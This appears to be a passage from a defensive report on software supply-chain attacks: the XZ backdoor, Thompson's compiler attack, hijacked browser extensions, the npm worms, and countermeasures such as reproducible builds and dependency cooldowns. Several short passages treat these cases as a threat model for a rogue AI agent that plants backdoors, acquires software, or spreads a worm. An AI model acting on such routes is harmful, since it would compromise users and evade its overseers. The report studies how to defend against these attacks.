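XZ's source code was available in a public repository, where anyone could follow each change, and in release archives, compressed bundles of source files that Tan prepared and uploaded. Debian and most other distributions built XZ from the archives. Part of the backdoor was only in the archives, so XZ built from the repository alone did not contain a working backdoor.

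XZ was also a reproducible package, so two honest parties who started from Tan's archive would have produced the same harmful file with the same hash. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins et al., 2024) makes the general point that a reproducible build doesn't help when it begins with a compromised archive. Somebody had to compare the archive with the repository to find the harmful code.

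The simplest way is to compare them file by file, but legitimate archives also differ from their repositories. Maintainers add manual pages and ready-made configuration scripts, so that users need fewer tools to build the program, and leave out files that only developers want. When Kekäläinen compared a later, legitimate XZ release with its repository, the differences included a configuration script of 26,434 lines and a change log of 17,392. Kekäläinen investigated whether a careful packager following good practice could have spotted the backdoor, and concluded that it was "not detectable with reasonable effort". Julien Malka, a NixOS developer, also thinks that comparing sources does not work well in practice, because harmless differences are so common.

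Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building XZ twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the snapshot that GitHub generates from the repository, and comparing the compiled libraries instead. If the archive adds only conveniences such as manual pages, the two libraries should be identical, even if the source files differ. Any difference between the libraries deserves investigation.

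Malka tried this on NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds each package from a precise recipe. The two libraries were identical with a current, clean version of XZ. They were also identical with the backdoored 5.6.1, because the backdoor targeted other distributions and NixOS's build did not contain it, even though it used Tan's archive. When Malka changed the build to include the backdoor, the libraries differed, and the one from the archive was about 48 kilobytes larger.

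The method works, but it would not have raised an alarm on NixOS in March 2024, because it can only detect changes that affect the file somebody builds. Malka admits that the article's title is "a little bit catchy". Debian and Fedora, whose builds did contain the backdoor, would have been better places to run it. Malka suggests that NixOS apply the comparison to every core package that relies on a maintainer's archive and hold back updates when it fails. That requires the core packages to be reproducible. Malka rebuilt them from 17 versions of the NixOS package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. XZ was reproducible every time, but in 12 of the versions one or two other packages were not.

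These two verdicts are compatible because Kekäläinen asked whether a person reading the new release could have noticed a problem, while Malka asked whether an automated comparison of two builds could have detected one. The evidence suggests that the automated comparison is more likely to succeed, provided that it runs on a system the attacker has targeted.

Another remedy is to remove the discrepancy between a project's repository and its release archive. Distributions can build from the repository, as Arch Linux began doing for XZ on 28 March 2024. Projects that want to keep their own archives can make them reproducible, so that anyone can generate the archive from the repository and compare hashes. PostgreSQL already does this, and Lins and colleagues recommend it. Both changes depend on thousands of separate projects. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 packages that popular server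 software on Debian relies on most, and found only 10 that used the automatically generated archive directly.

Debian has since started to audit this part of the chain. In March 2026 Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes the practice, reported the launch of debaudit, a service that checks whether Debian's source packages faithfully represent the original project's source or Debian's own packaging repository. In January a contributor to the Debian mailing-list thread *Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026) had said that about 8% of the original archives in Debian unstable could not be shown to match the projects' own, and thought this severely undermined reproducible builds. Comparing archives would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, however, because Debian's copy matched the archive Tan had published. That check catches tampering between a project and Debian, but to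 catch a dishonest maintainer, defenders still need to compare the archive with the project's repository.

### How much software others can rebuild

Debian publishes the most detailed figures. A service there rebuilds the packages that users actually download and checks whether the results are identical. In May 2026, Levsen reported that, for ordinary PC processors, 97.2% of packages matched in the coming release, forky, and 95.6% in the current one, trixie. The rate was about 91% for two less common processor types. It was only 82.7% for trixie's security updates, though 15 source packages accounted for the shortfall. A separate test by Reproducible Builds, which looks for anything that could make builds differ, found 95.2% of forky's 37,469 source packages reproducible.

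Debian also turned the goal into a rule that month. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now stops a package from entering the testing branch if it is new and nobody can reproduce it, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible may stay for now.

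In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) rebuilt 29 snapshots of the NixOS package collection from 2015 to 2024. The share of packages that were reproducible rose from about 35% in the early years to 93% in 2024, even as the collection grew. Dates written into files were a common reason that packages were not reproducible. Since NixOS used precise build recipes throughout, Malka and colleagues conclude that such recipes are not enough by themselves to make packages reproducible.

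The public registries are well behind Debian, mainly because they lack build records. Debian runs its own build servers and keeps a description of each build. On npm or PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the result. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a reproducible package from a verifiable one. A package is verifiable only if an outsider can also work out, starting from the published file, which source, tools and instructions were used to build it.

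They tested the latest versions, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages on four registries. Their system looked for the right source code, rebuilt the package with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published file. They also counted near matches, which differed only in time stamps, documentation or other content that never runs. The table gives the results for packages without a provenance record, and the last column is the product of the other two.

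| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

Even these figures make the registries look better than they are, because the sample left out packages that link to no public repository, and between 15% and 42% of packages, depending on the registry, have no valid link. The usual obstacle to reproducing a published package was finding the exact version of its source. The builds were mostly consistent. When Solarin and colleagues built each package twice on their own server, the two files were identical in at least 93% of cases on every registry. An earlier study by Benedetti and colleagues, which *AROMA+* (2026) summarises, had concluded that modest changes to tools would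 make nearly all packages in six ecosystems reproducible. But it compared local builds with each other, not with the published files, so missing records of the source version did not affect its results.

Packages with provenance records matched more often, at about 53% overall on npm, but only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had a record. Most of the advantage came from the habits of the projects that publish such records. When Solarin and colleagues ignored the records for the same packages, the share that matched fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. They recommend that registries also record build tool versions and any changes that an automated workflow makes to the source before it publishes. Differences in tools, altered source and workflow-generated files accounted for 61% of the causes they identified when files did not match exactly.

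A high rebuild rate protects users only if people or software act on the results. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration called repro-threshold, in which a Debian machine installs a package only if two independent rebuilders confirm it and all its dependencies. On Android, the Neo Store app can restrict itself to reproducible apps, and by that month two thirds of the apps in the IzzyOnDroid collection were reproducible.

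An AI agent that had taken over a build server would face the same check as a human intruder. An agent that maintained its own project could pass the check by putting harmful code in the published source, just as Tan could have. A match between the program and its source would still help investigators, because they would know that the source contains the code for everything the program does.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

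Rebuilding also works only if the tools have not been tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained this problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler, the program that turns source code into a file a computer can run, is itself usually compiled with its previous version. Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor when it compiles the login program, and adds the same behaviour to any new compiler it builds. The source code of both programs can then be clean, so reading it would not reveal the backdoor.

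Agreement between reproducible builds is therefore not conclusive if the builders share a compiler. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) notes that independent parties who all run the same compromised compiler will get matching files that contain the harmful code. XZ raised a milder version of the problem. NixOS needs XZ early on to unpack the source of other basic tools, so Malka's comparison has to assume that a harmful XZ did not interfere with the second build. Malka considers such interference extremely difficult. In 2024, the day after Freund's public warning, Debian stopped its builds as a precaution and reinstalled its build machines from the stable release.

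David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation with a test called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler and s is its source code. The tester needs a second compiler, T, preferably with a separate history.

1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, A₁ = T(s). Its file will differ from A, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as s prescribes.
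2. Compile s again with A₁, which gives A₂ = A₁(s).
3. Compare A₂ with A.

If A is honest and was built from s by a copy of itself, A₂ and A should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produce the same file from the same source. A compiler like Thompson's would fail the test, since T would not pass on the hidden behaviour. Wheeler allows T to have other flaws, as long as it does not carry the same attack. The compilation also has to be reproducible, or honest compilers would fail too. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read s.

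Developers of bootstrappable builds try to reduce how much compiled code people have to trust. They begin with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Guix, a distribution closely related to NixOS, starts from a 357-byte program.

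## Browser extensions and packages that were useful before they turned harmful

People choose browser extensions, small add-on programs that block advertisements, translate pages or manage tabs, because they are useful, and programmers choose packages for the same reason. Most people who ran XZ Utils, by contrast, got it with Linux rather than choosing it. Some extensions and packages worked as promised for years before an update made them harmful. They are the closest human precedent for an AI that gains access by offering software people want.

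### event-stream, 2018

Dominic Tarr wrote the npm package event-stream in 2011 to help programs handle data that arrives piece by piece. By 2018, at least 3,931 other packages depended on it, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, Changelog's interview with Tarr, reports 2 million downloads a week. Tarr had more than 400 packages on npm, no longer used event-stream, and had not added a feature to it in five years.

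Around the start of September 2018, a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed Tarr, said that event-stream had been useful, and offered to spend a few hours a week maintaining it. Nobody had offered before. Tarr gladly accepted and gave the volunteer the right to publish new versions. In *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), Tarr later explained that the author of a popular package gets nothing for maintaining it once it stops being fun, and that sharing publishing rights had been normal since npm's early days.

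The volunteer's first changes were harmless. Version 3.3.6, released on 9 September, added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which another account had published a month earlier. That package was also harmless until a version with harmful code came out on 5 October. npm normally fetches the newest version of a dependency within the range the package's author allows, so new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 began to include the harmful code, although event-stream itself had not changed.

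Snyk puts the number of downloads at 8 million, but the code did nothing on almost every machine because, as with Orion, the attacker was interested in very few of them. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The code entered the app when Copay's developers built a release, then tried to steal the account details and private keys of customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first said that no public release contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. Tarr told Changelog that the attack had failed completely. Neither npm nor Snyk reports a theft, though Copay told its users to assume that their keys might no longer be safe.

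Users discovered the attack by accident, as with XZ. On 29 October a developer reported an unexplained warning message from nodemon, a programming tool that used event-stream. On 20 November, 46 days after the harmful release, another user, FallingSnow, publicly said they suspected an attack. Tarr could not withdraw the release. A couple of weeks after the handover, Tarr had disowned about 340 old packages and also given up access to event-stream because somebody else seemed to be looking after it. npm removed the harmful versions on 26 November, the day the story spread widely, and took control of event-stream.

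Tarr thinks that an old maintainer who still had access would have fixed the problem quietly within the original discussion. If so, an easy precaution is to let the previous owner withdraw releases for some time after a handover. Tarr also suggested rebuilding every dependency from its public source and comparing the results, which would have exposed the extra content in the published file. To address the neglect that made the offer so welcome, Tarr proposed that companies pay maintainers or, preferably, that people who depend on a package help maintain it.

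### The Great Suspender, 2020 to 2021

The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending inactive tabs. It had about 2 million users. Its public code repository dated from September 2012, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed it to a new owner. In a GitHub announcement, Oemcke mentioned a purchase but did not identify the buyer.

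Anyone may copy open-source code, but McConnell (2021) points out in *Malware in open-source web extensions* that the store account that sends updates to users belongs to one person, who can sell it. There is a market for such accounts, and the technology site gHacks reports that companies contact the creators of popular extensions all the time. In Labnol's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision*, a developer describes selling an extension with more than 30,000 users after receiving an offer by e-mail. In 2020, the developer of Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender, worn out by the upkeep, sold both to an undisclosed group. Nano Defender, which had more than 200,000 users, immediately began collecting their personal data.

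The Great Suspender's buyer waited about four months before releasing version 7.1.8 in October 2020. The new version ran code from an outside server and had a new permission to intercept and change web requests, supposedly for a screenshot feature. McConnell, a user, noticed the update only because the extension announced its updates, as hardly any others did. The update came with no list of changes, and the version in the store did not match the public code.

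One user reported the extension to Google on 29 October. On 3 November McConnell, posting as calumapplepie, started a GitHub discussion, *URGENT* (2020), to collect the evidence. The outside server appeared to belong to a legitimate web statistics project until 6 November, when another user showed that it did not. It is still not fully known what the code did, because the server could change it at any time. The investigators suspected advertising fraud and tracking, and those who analysed saved copies of the code found no password theft.

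CNCF's *The Great Suspender*, an entry in a catalogue of supply chain attacks, cites a 23 November 2020 report that Microsoft Edge had begun flagging the extension as malware. The owner soon released a version without the harmful code but kept the new permissions. Most users never received that version, apparently because version 7.1.8 had turned off automatic updates. Google disabled the extension in users' browsers on 4 February 2021, 98 days after the report of 29 October.

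McConnell blames the delay partly on an understaffed store and partly on users' reactions. Users who found out were angry, perhaps reported the extension to Google, uninstalled it and left the discussion. New threads then pushed the warning out of sight. The warning attracted wide attention only in January, after McConnell added "urgent" to its title, and Google acted about a month after the first news reports. The extension went undetected for at most about five weeks, but users were exposed for much longer. Early detection is therefore not enough to protect users unless the store or registry also acts.

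### ShadyPanda, reported in December 2025

The attackers behind event-stream and The Great Suspender took over software that already had users, but the group that Koi Security calls ShadyPanda seems to have built its own audience. In December 2025 Koi, which sells a service for checking extensions, reported that the group had operated for seven years and reached 4.3 million users of Chrome and Edge.

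Clean Master, an extension for clearing stored browser data, was one of five extensions that changed behaviour without any reported change of owner. They had "operated normally since 2018", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, until an update in mid-2024. They then began to contact a server every hour and run whatever code it supplied. According to SecurityWeek, Koi observed them sending out data that included the addresses of visited pages and enough technical detail to recognise each browser. Clean Master had "Featured" and "Verified" badges, which made it look trustworthy. The badges may have been deserved when the store awarded them, but they did not show that a later version was safe.

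Koi's summary, reproduced in a forum post by nicolaasjan in *4.3 Million Browsers Infected*, also covers five more extensions from the same publisher. WeTab, which replaces the browser's new-tab page, had 3 million users, and the other four had about a million together. Koi said that these extensions recorded every page visited, every search and every mouse click. Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware*, citing Koi's findings, reported that they were still collecting data on 1 December. The publisher put all five on Edge in about 2023, so they gained their 4 million users in roughly two years. How long they were harmless, if they ever were, is less clear than for Clean Master.

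In a follow-up, Koi's *DarkSpectre*, the company raised its total to 5.6 million:

| Extensions | Users, according to Koi | What Koi reported |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Master and four others | 300,000 | Turned harmful in mid-2024 |
| WeTab and four others | 4 million | Collecting browsing data in December 2025 |
| More than 100 found later | 1.3 million | 9 harmful, more than 85 harmless so far |

The higher victim total therefore includes many people whose extensions have done nothing harmful. Koi calls these extensions "sleepers" because they are connected to the same network of websites and publishers, and because some of the group's extensions were clean for more than five years before they changed. These are good reasons to watch them, but they do not show that every one will turn harmful.

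CyberInsider's *7-year Chrome and Edge extension campaign infected 4.3 million users* reports that Koi found the group after noticing odd behaviour in several extensions. By then, nearly a year and a half had passed since the update to Clean Master. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* reports that Google and Microsoft told the press the harmful extensions were no longer in their stores. But Koi's follow-up listed WeTab as available in the Chrome store, with more than 300,000 installations.

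### Permissions, updates and review

The buyer of The Great Suspender inherited the permissions that users had granted to Oemcke's version, as the buyer of any self-updating program would. CNCF notes that Chrome updates extensions automatically by default, so most active users received the harmful version without doing anything.

Koi says that stores check an extension once, when the developer uploads it, while the publisher can update it at any time. Koi sells a product that analyses every version, so it has a commercial reason to say this. But McConnell, who had nothing to sell, described the Chrome store's review in 2021 as minimal, and Clean Master's update got through in 2024. The harmful code in Clean Master and The Great Suspender would have been hard to catch even with a careful review of each update, because both extensions ran code from a server that the store never received.

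These cases make adoption look easier than it is for someone starting from nothing. Tarr gave away a package with millions of downloads after one friendly e-mail, and Oemcke's buyer acquired 2 million users without being publicly identified. An AI agent can write an e-mail and do routine maintenance, but it would also need money to buy an extension. Nobody knows how many such offers owners refuse, or how many useful extensions fail to find users, because reports like these include only the successful attempts. Owners can protect their users by asking who a volunteer is and requiring a second person to approve releases, which would work equally well against a human and an AI.

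### Defences aimed at the later versions

Narrower permissions limit the damage an extension can do after it turns harmful, and can also expose it beforehand. Koi links ShadyPanda to 18 other extensions, with 2.2 million users, that collected information about business meetings. They were functional meeting timers, video downloaders and similar tools, but every one requested access to at least 28 video-conferencing services. One of them, a downloader for Twitter videos, had no use for any of those services. A store could refuse requests that don't fit an extension's stated purpose. This is harder with ad blockers and tab managers, which need broad access to work. A reader commenting on McConnell's article suggests giving broad permissions only to open-source extensions that the store has built, or at least rebuilt, from the public code.

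Another defence is for the browser to hold back any new version that requests more access until the user agrees. The Great Suspender did request more, but its new owner had an explanation ready, and many users would probably have clicked "accept". A notice about the change of owner would have been more useful, because the store page still named Oemcke after the sale and the privacy policy did not mention the new owner or the new tracking. A notice in June would have given users four months to uninstall the extension before the harmful update. Such a notice would not have helped against ShadyPanda, where the publisher apparently stayed the same.

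Dependency auditing can help in a similar way for packages. In September 2018, a new maintainer published event-stream's first release in about two years, and within days the package gained a dependency that was only a month old. Together, these changes would justify a closer look before installing the update, though they don't prove bad intent. A short cooldown would have helped less, because the harmful version was public for more than six weeks before anyone raised the alarm.

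Reviewers can check an update properly only if they can see the code that will run. In early 2021 Google was introducing Manifest V3, a set of rules for Chrome extensions that includes a ban on running code loaded from a remote server. McConnell expected it to make a case like The Great Suspender much easier to identify, but not to stop one like Nano Defender. McConnell wrote at the time that Firefox already had such a ban, and that Mozilla also required source code from which it could reproduce the extension and regularly vetted a list of recommended extensions. Harmful extensions still reached Firefox. Koi counts 1.05 million users of one set of them on Firefox and Opera, though nearly a million of these users had installed a single Opera extension. To enforce a ban on remote code, Koi recommends running each new version and observing what it does, as well as reading its code.

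If a harmful update gets through, the store has to remove the extension from users' machines as well as from its own pages. Google did so with The Great Suspender, and many people lost their suspended tabs when it disappeared. Windows Central warned that the ShadyPanda extensions remained installed after they were delisted, so users had to find and delete them by hand. npm could stop new downloads of the harmful event-stream release, but developers who already had it needed to update. Removal also doesn't recover anything already stolen. Copay told its customers to install a clean version and then send all their money to a new wallet, because a thief who had copied the old keys could still use them.

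## The npm worms of 2025 and 2026: fast spread and fast discovery

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in *Dune*, began to spread through npm by stealing developers' publishing tokens. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine or account to another.

Such a worm needs only one compromised package to start. A developer or a company's build server installs the package, and the worm searches that machine for credentials. If it finds a publishing token, it can log in to the registry as the developer, as NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explained, and add itself to the developer's other packages. Everyone who installs the new versions gives it another chance to find a token. Trent notes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) that the attacker has nothing more to do after the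 initial foothold. None of this requires AI. The attacker also doesn't have to write useful software or win over a maintainer, because the packages already have users.

### From Shai-Hulud to ChainDrop

CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the September outbreak to tinycolor, a package for handling colours. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company learned of the worm on 14 September, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known signs of it. GitHub does not say when the first harmful version appeared, so we can't tell from its account how long the worm went undetected.

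The size of the outbreak depends on whether one counts packages or versions of them. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) counted over 500 packages, while CSA Singapore counted over 180. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 harmful versions of them, which would explain both numbers.

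GitHub then announced that npm would accept new versions in only three ways: from a maintainer's own computer with a second factor, with a token that expires after seven days, or through trusted publishing. It planned to introduce the changes gradually, but a second outbreak began before it had finished. Fortinet dates the earliest report of that outbreak to 24 November 2025. BeyondMachines lists packages from Zapier, Postman, PostHog and other well-known software companies among those hit. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) puts the number of packages hit in the two outbreaks and the August 2025 attack on Nx at more than 1,300.

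Sonatype's *A History of Software Supply Chain Attacks* lists more waves of self-spreading npm malware in April, May, June and August 2026. The June wave, called Miasma, hit hundreds of npm packages. StepSecurity reports that an automated system disabled 73 of Microsoft's code repositories during that wave, 39 of them within 38 seconds. Malware of the same family also reached PyPI in June. Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*, a security advisory, describes how an attacker used a stolen long-lived token to publish two harmful versions of the pantheon-agents package, although its source repository was clean.

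*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the August wave, ChainDrop, affected more than 400 packages with over two billion monthly installations. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count on the same day, and Sonatype counted 2,225 harmful versions in that month's Shai-Hulud wave. The two billion figure measures how often the packages are normally installed. Nobody seems to know how many machines installed a harmful version.

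Microsoft thinks ChainDrop began with stolen maintainer credentials. A single stolen token could then lead to a harmful release of every package its owner could publish. Many of these releases had no matching change in the project's public source code, which gave defenders something to look for. But the worm could also publish through some projects' approved release workflows, and those versions could carry valid provenance.

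An AI agent could in principle write such a worm and let it spread without moving the agent's own weights. But the worm would be conspicuous, because security companies notice when hundreds of packages from unrelated publishers release new versions at almost the same time. By contrast, Clean Master, which changed quietly and didn't spread to other software, went undetected for more than a year.

### Attacks that lasted minutes or hours

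Exposure time, or how long the registry offered a harmful version, is easier to establish when an attack involves a single package. The best documented case is the attack on axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026) puts its downloads at about 101 million a week, and Datadog counts 174,000 other packages that depend on it.

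Solar Designer (2026), writing on a security mailing list, quotes the post-mortem by axios's lead maintainer. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. A message there said something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer willingly installed the supposed update, which was malware that gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the npm account.

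The attacker published one harmful version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026 and another at about 01:00. Outsiders detected the attack around the time of the second release and reported it on the project's page, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. From 01:38 a collaborator, DigitalBrainJS, told users about the deleted reports and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15. The attack went undetected for about 40 minutes, but the first harmful version was available for 2 hours 54 minutes. At its average rate, npm would have served about 1.7 million copies of axios in that time, though many would have been older versions.

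A week earlier, an attacker had published two harmful versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling different AI models. These versions were on PyPI for 46 minutes. Daniel Hnyk found 46,996 downloads in that time, according to *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). That is about 17 a second, so most must have come from automated systems. Datadog judged with reasonable confidence that a different group carried out the axios attack.

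The shortest of these cases is the November 2026 compromise of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents. The first harmful version was available for at most 38 minutes and the second for 12 to 22, depending on which security company's timings are used. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives release times of 20:35 and 21:08 UTC on 17 November. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the first version was gone by 21:13. Both were gone by about 21:20 according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, or by 21:30 according to Read.

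Fewer people were exposed than with axios. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 200 in 50 minutes, and Read found that the attacker captured at most 50 batches of stolen data, any of which could contain working passwords to a company's cloud systems. By 22 November Microsoft had not said how the attacker was able to publish, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. KBY also points out that removing a harmful release doesn't stop the attacker from publishing another. Registries can deal with this by suspending publishing rights as soon as they remove the first version.

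### Why removal takes longer than detection

In both the axios and agent-framework cases, most of the exposure came after somebody had detected the attack. Endor Labs, which sells a scanner, says it detected each agent-framework version within three minutes of publication. The first version remained available for up to 35 more minutes. With axios, about three quarters of the exposure came after the first detections.

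Registries hesitate to remove packages automatically because scanners make mistakes. GitHub says that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, scans every version for malware, and finds harmful code in hundreds of packages daily. A person confirms each detection before npm acts. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of packages, automatic removal would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day. Scanning before publication allows time to check detections carefully without exposing users to malware. npm now does this for versions that wait for a maintainer's approval.

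GitHub made other changes in 2026 to slow the worms down. GitHub reports that since June, npm has blocked important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after an e-mail address change or a login with a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to respond to a takeover. Version 12 of npm's installation tool also stops packages from running their own scripts during installation unless the user approves them. This removes the worms' usual way of starting, but it is inconvenient because some popular packages need these scripts.

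Fast removal does not help people whose credentials the code has already sent out. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft advises rebuilding affected environments and renewing any credentials that might have been exposed. Forty minutes on PyPI may be enough for an attacker to steal passwords, though it offers little to one who wants a lasting foothold, and the same would be true if the attacker were an AI agent.

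### What dependency auditing can recognise

Companies that audit their dependencies do so in several ways, but only human review and scanners that examine behaviour can recognise a harmful version that nobody has reported.

| Tool | What it provides | Can it recognise something new? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | The exact version and hash of each dependency | No, but it keeps new versions out until somebody updates it |
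| SBOM (software bill of materials) | An inventory of the components in a program | No |
| Advisory database | Reported flaws and compromised versions | No |
| Behaviour scanner | A warning when code does something suspicious | Sometimes |
| Human audit record | Evidence that a named reviewer has examined a version | Yes, if the reviewer spots the problem |

A lockfile prevents the kind of automatic change that brought harmful code into event-stream. Datadog points out that accepting any compatible newer version of a dependency means trusting code that nobody has written yet. If a project has a lockfile and its build server follows it, every build uses the same files until somebody chooses to update. Hnyk found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict its version enough to exclude the harmful releases. A lockfile does not help someone who creates or updates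 it while a harmful version is available, because it then records that version.

An SBOM is useful mainly after an attack. A hospital that has SBOMs for the programs it bought can search them for a compromised component without waiting for every supplier to reply. To catch brief attacks, suppliers need to create an SBOM at each build. If the build on 17 November used a harmful version of agent-framework, an SBOM made the following week might list a clean one. Datadog adds that the versions an AI coding agent has used are hard to track, which is another reason to record them automatically.

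Databases of known flaws depend on somebody filing a report. GitHub publishes details of compromised packages in its Advisory Database, and Dependabot, its tool for keeping dependencies up to date, warns projects that use them. These warnings are very effective the day after an attack, but they couldn't have helped someone who installed axios at 00:30 on 31 March, before anyone had detected the compromise. The United Nations University warned that even afterwards, neither npm's standard audit command nor a look through the installed files would reveal it. The university advised companies to search their build logs for installations made while the compromised package was available.

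Behaviour scanners read a package's code, or run it in isolation, and look for behaviour that its purpose doesn't explain, such as a colour library collecting passwords. They can flag a harmful version minutes after publication, as Endor Labs did. But Datadog, which makes a free scanner called GuardDog, acknowledges that such tools detect only what their rules describe. Scanners can also miss known threats. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September npm's scanning missed an already documented worm in four releases, where Aikido found it. Using several scanners from different makers reduces the chance that all of them miss the same threat.

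Other checks compare a release with the project's usual practice, without examining what the code does. Willison suggests treating a package version as suspicious if it has no matching release on GitHub, a check that would have flagged axios and agent-framework. Axios had also gained a new dependency whose first version was 18 hours old. Event-stream had shown a weaker form of the same warning sign.

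Human audit records are best developed for the programming language Rust. Mozilla's cargo-vet tool checks each of a project's dependencies against a list of reviews. Each review records that a particular person examined a particular version, or the differences between two versions, and found that it met written criteria. Projects can import reviews from organisations they trust, so one review can serve many users. If a dependency has no review, the check fails until somebody examines it or records an exception.

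A review requirement like cargo-vet's would have stopped the harmful axios and agent-framework versions if their registries had had one, because nobody would have reviewed those versions yet. The obstacle is labour. A typical npm package has dozens of dependencies to review, and projects that adopt cargo-vet usually start by exempting the ones they already use. Reviewers can also miss things, as the difficulty of spotting the XZ backdoor suggests.

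Auditing tools are also software with access to valuable machines. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to a compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, which exposed a publishing token. The remedy is to treat a scanner like any other dependency, by pinning its version and running it where it can't read publishing credentials.

### A cooldown with real times

A cooldown relies on other people discovering harmful versions quickly. A project with a cooldown waits for a period c after a version is published before installing it. If a registry publishes a harmful version at time p and removes it at time r, the project can install it no earlier than p + c. The cooldown blocks the version if the registry has removed it by then, that is, if r − p ≤ c.

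Suppose the photo program uses axios and accepts compatible new versions. Its build server starts a build at 01:30 UTC on 31 March 2026, when the harmful version 1.14.1 is 69 minutes old. Without a cooldown, the server installs it. A one-hour cooldown doesn't help, because it ended at 01:21. With a 12-hour cooldown, the server can't install version 1.14.1 before 12:21. npm removes that version nine hours earlier, so the server uses the clean version 1.14.0, and the developer may never learn that anything happened.

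The table applies the same test to other cases. For XZ it uses the time until the public warning.

| Harmful release | Time available | 1-hour cooldown | 12-hour cooldown | 7-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | up to 38 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| LiteLLM, both versions | 46 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| axios 1.14.1 | 2 hours 54 minutes | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
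| Nx, August 2025 | about 4 hours | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | 34 days | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| event-stream's harmful dependency | 52 days | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

Datadog calls 12 hours an aggressive lower bound and says that most advice recommends a week. Yarn and pnpm, two alternatives to npm's own installation tool, added the setting in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. Since July, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version. Datadog reported in February that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

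### Two objections to waiting

One objection is that a cooldown also delays security fixes. Sonatype warns that AI has shortened the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use by attackers to hours. If so, waiting a week to install an urgent fix could be more dangerous than installing it at once.

The usual reply is to exempt security fixes, as Dependabot does by proposing them immediately while ordinary updates wait. This answers most of the objection, since few releases repair a serious flaw. But if a maintainer publishes a fix without announcing the flaw, the fix will wait like any other update. Maintainers can prevent this by filing an advisory when they release the fix.

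The other objection is that waiting works only if somebody else installs the package first. An expert quoted in *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* acknowledges this, recommending a waiting period "so you're not the first to find a malicious package." According to the objection, if every user waited a week, they would all discover the harm at once, a week later.

But security companies and registries can check a new package before any user installs it. Endor Labs examined agent-framework because the company scans new packages, and it would have done so even if every customer had been waiting to install. npm's own scanning doesn't depend on users installing packages either. If everyone observed a cooldown, scanners would still detect the malicious code they can recognise about as fast as they do now, and there would be far fewer victims.

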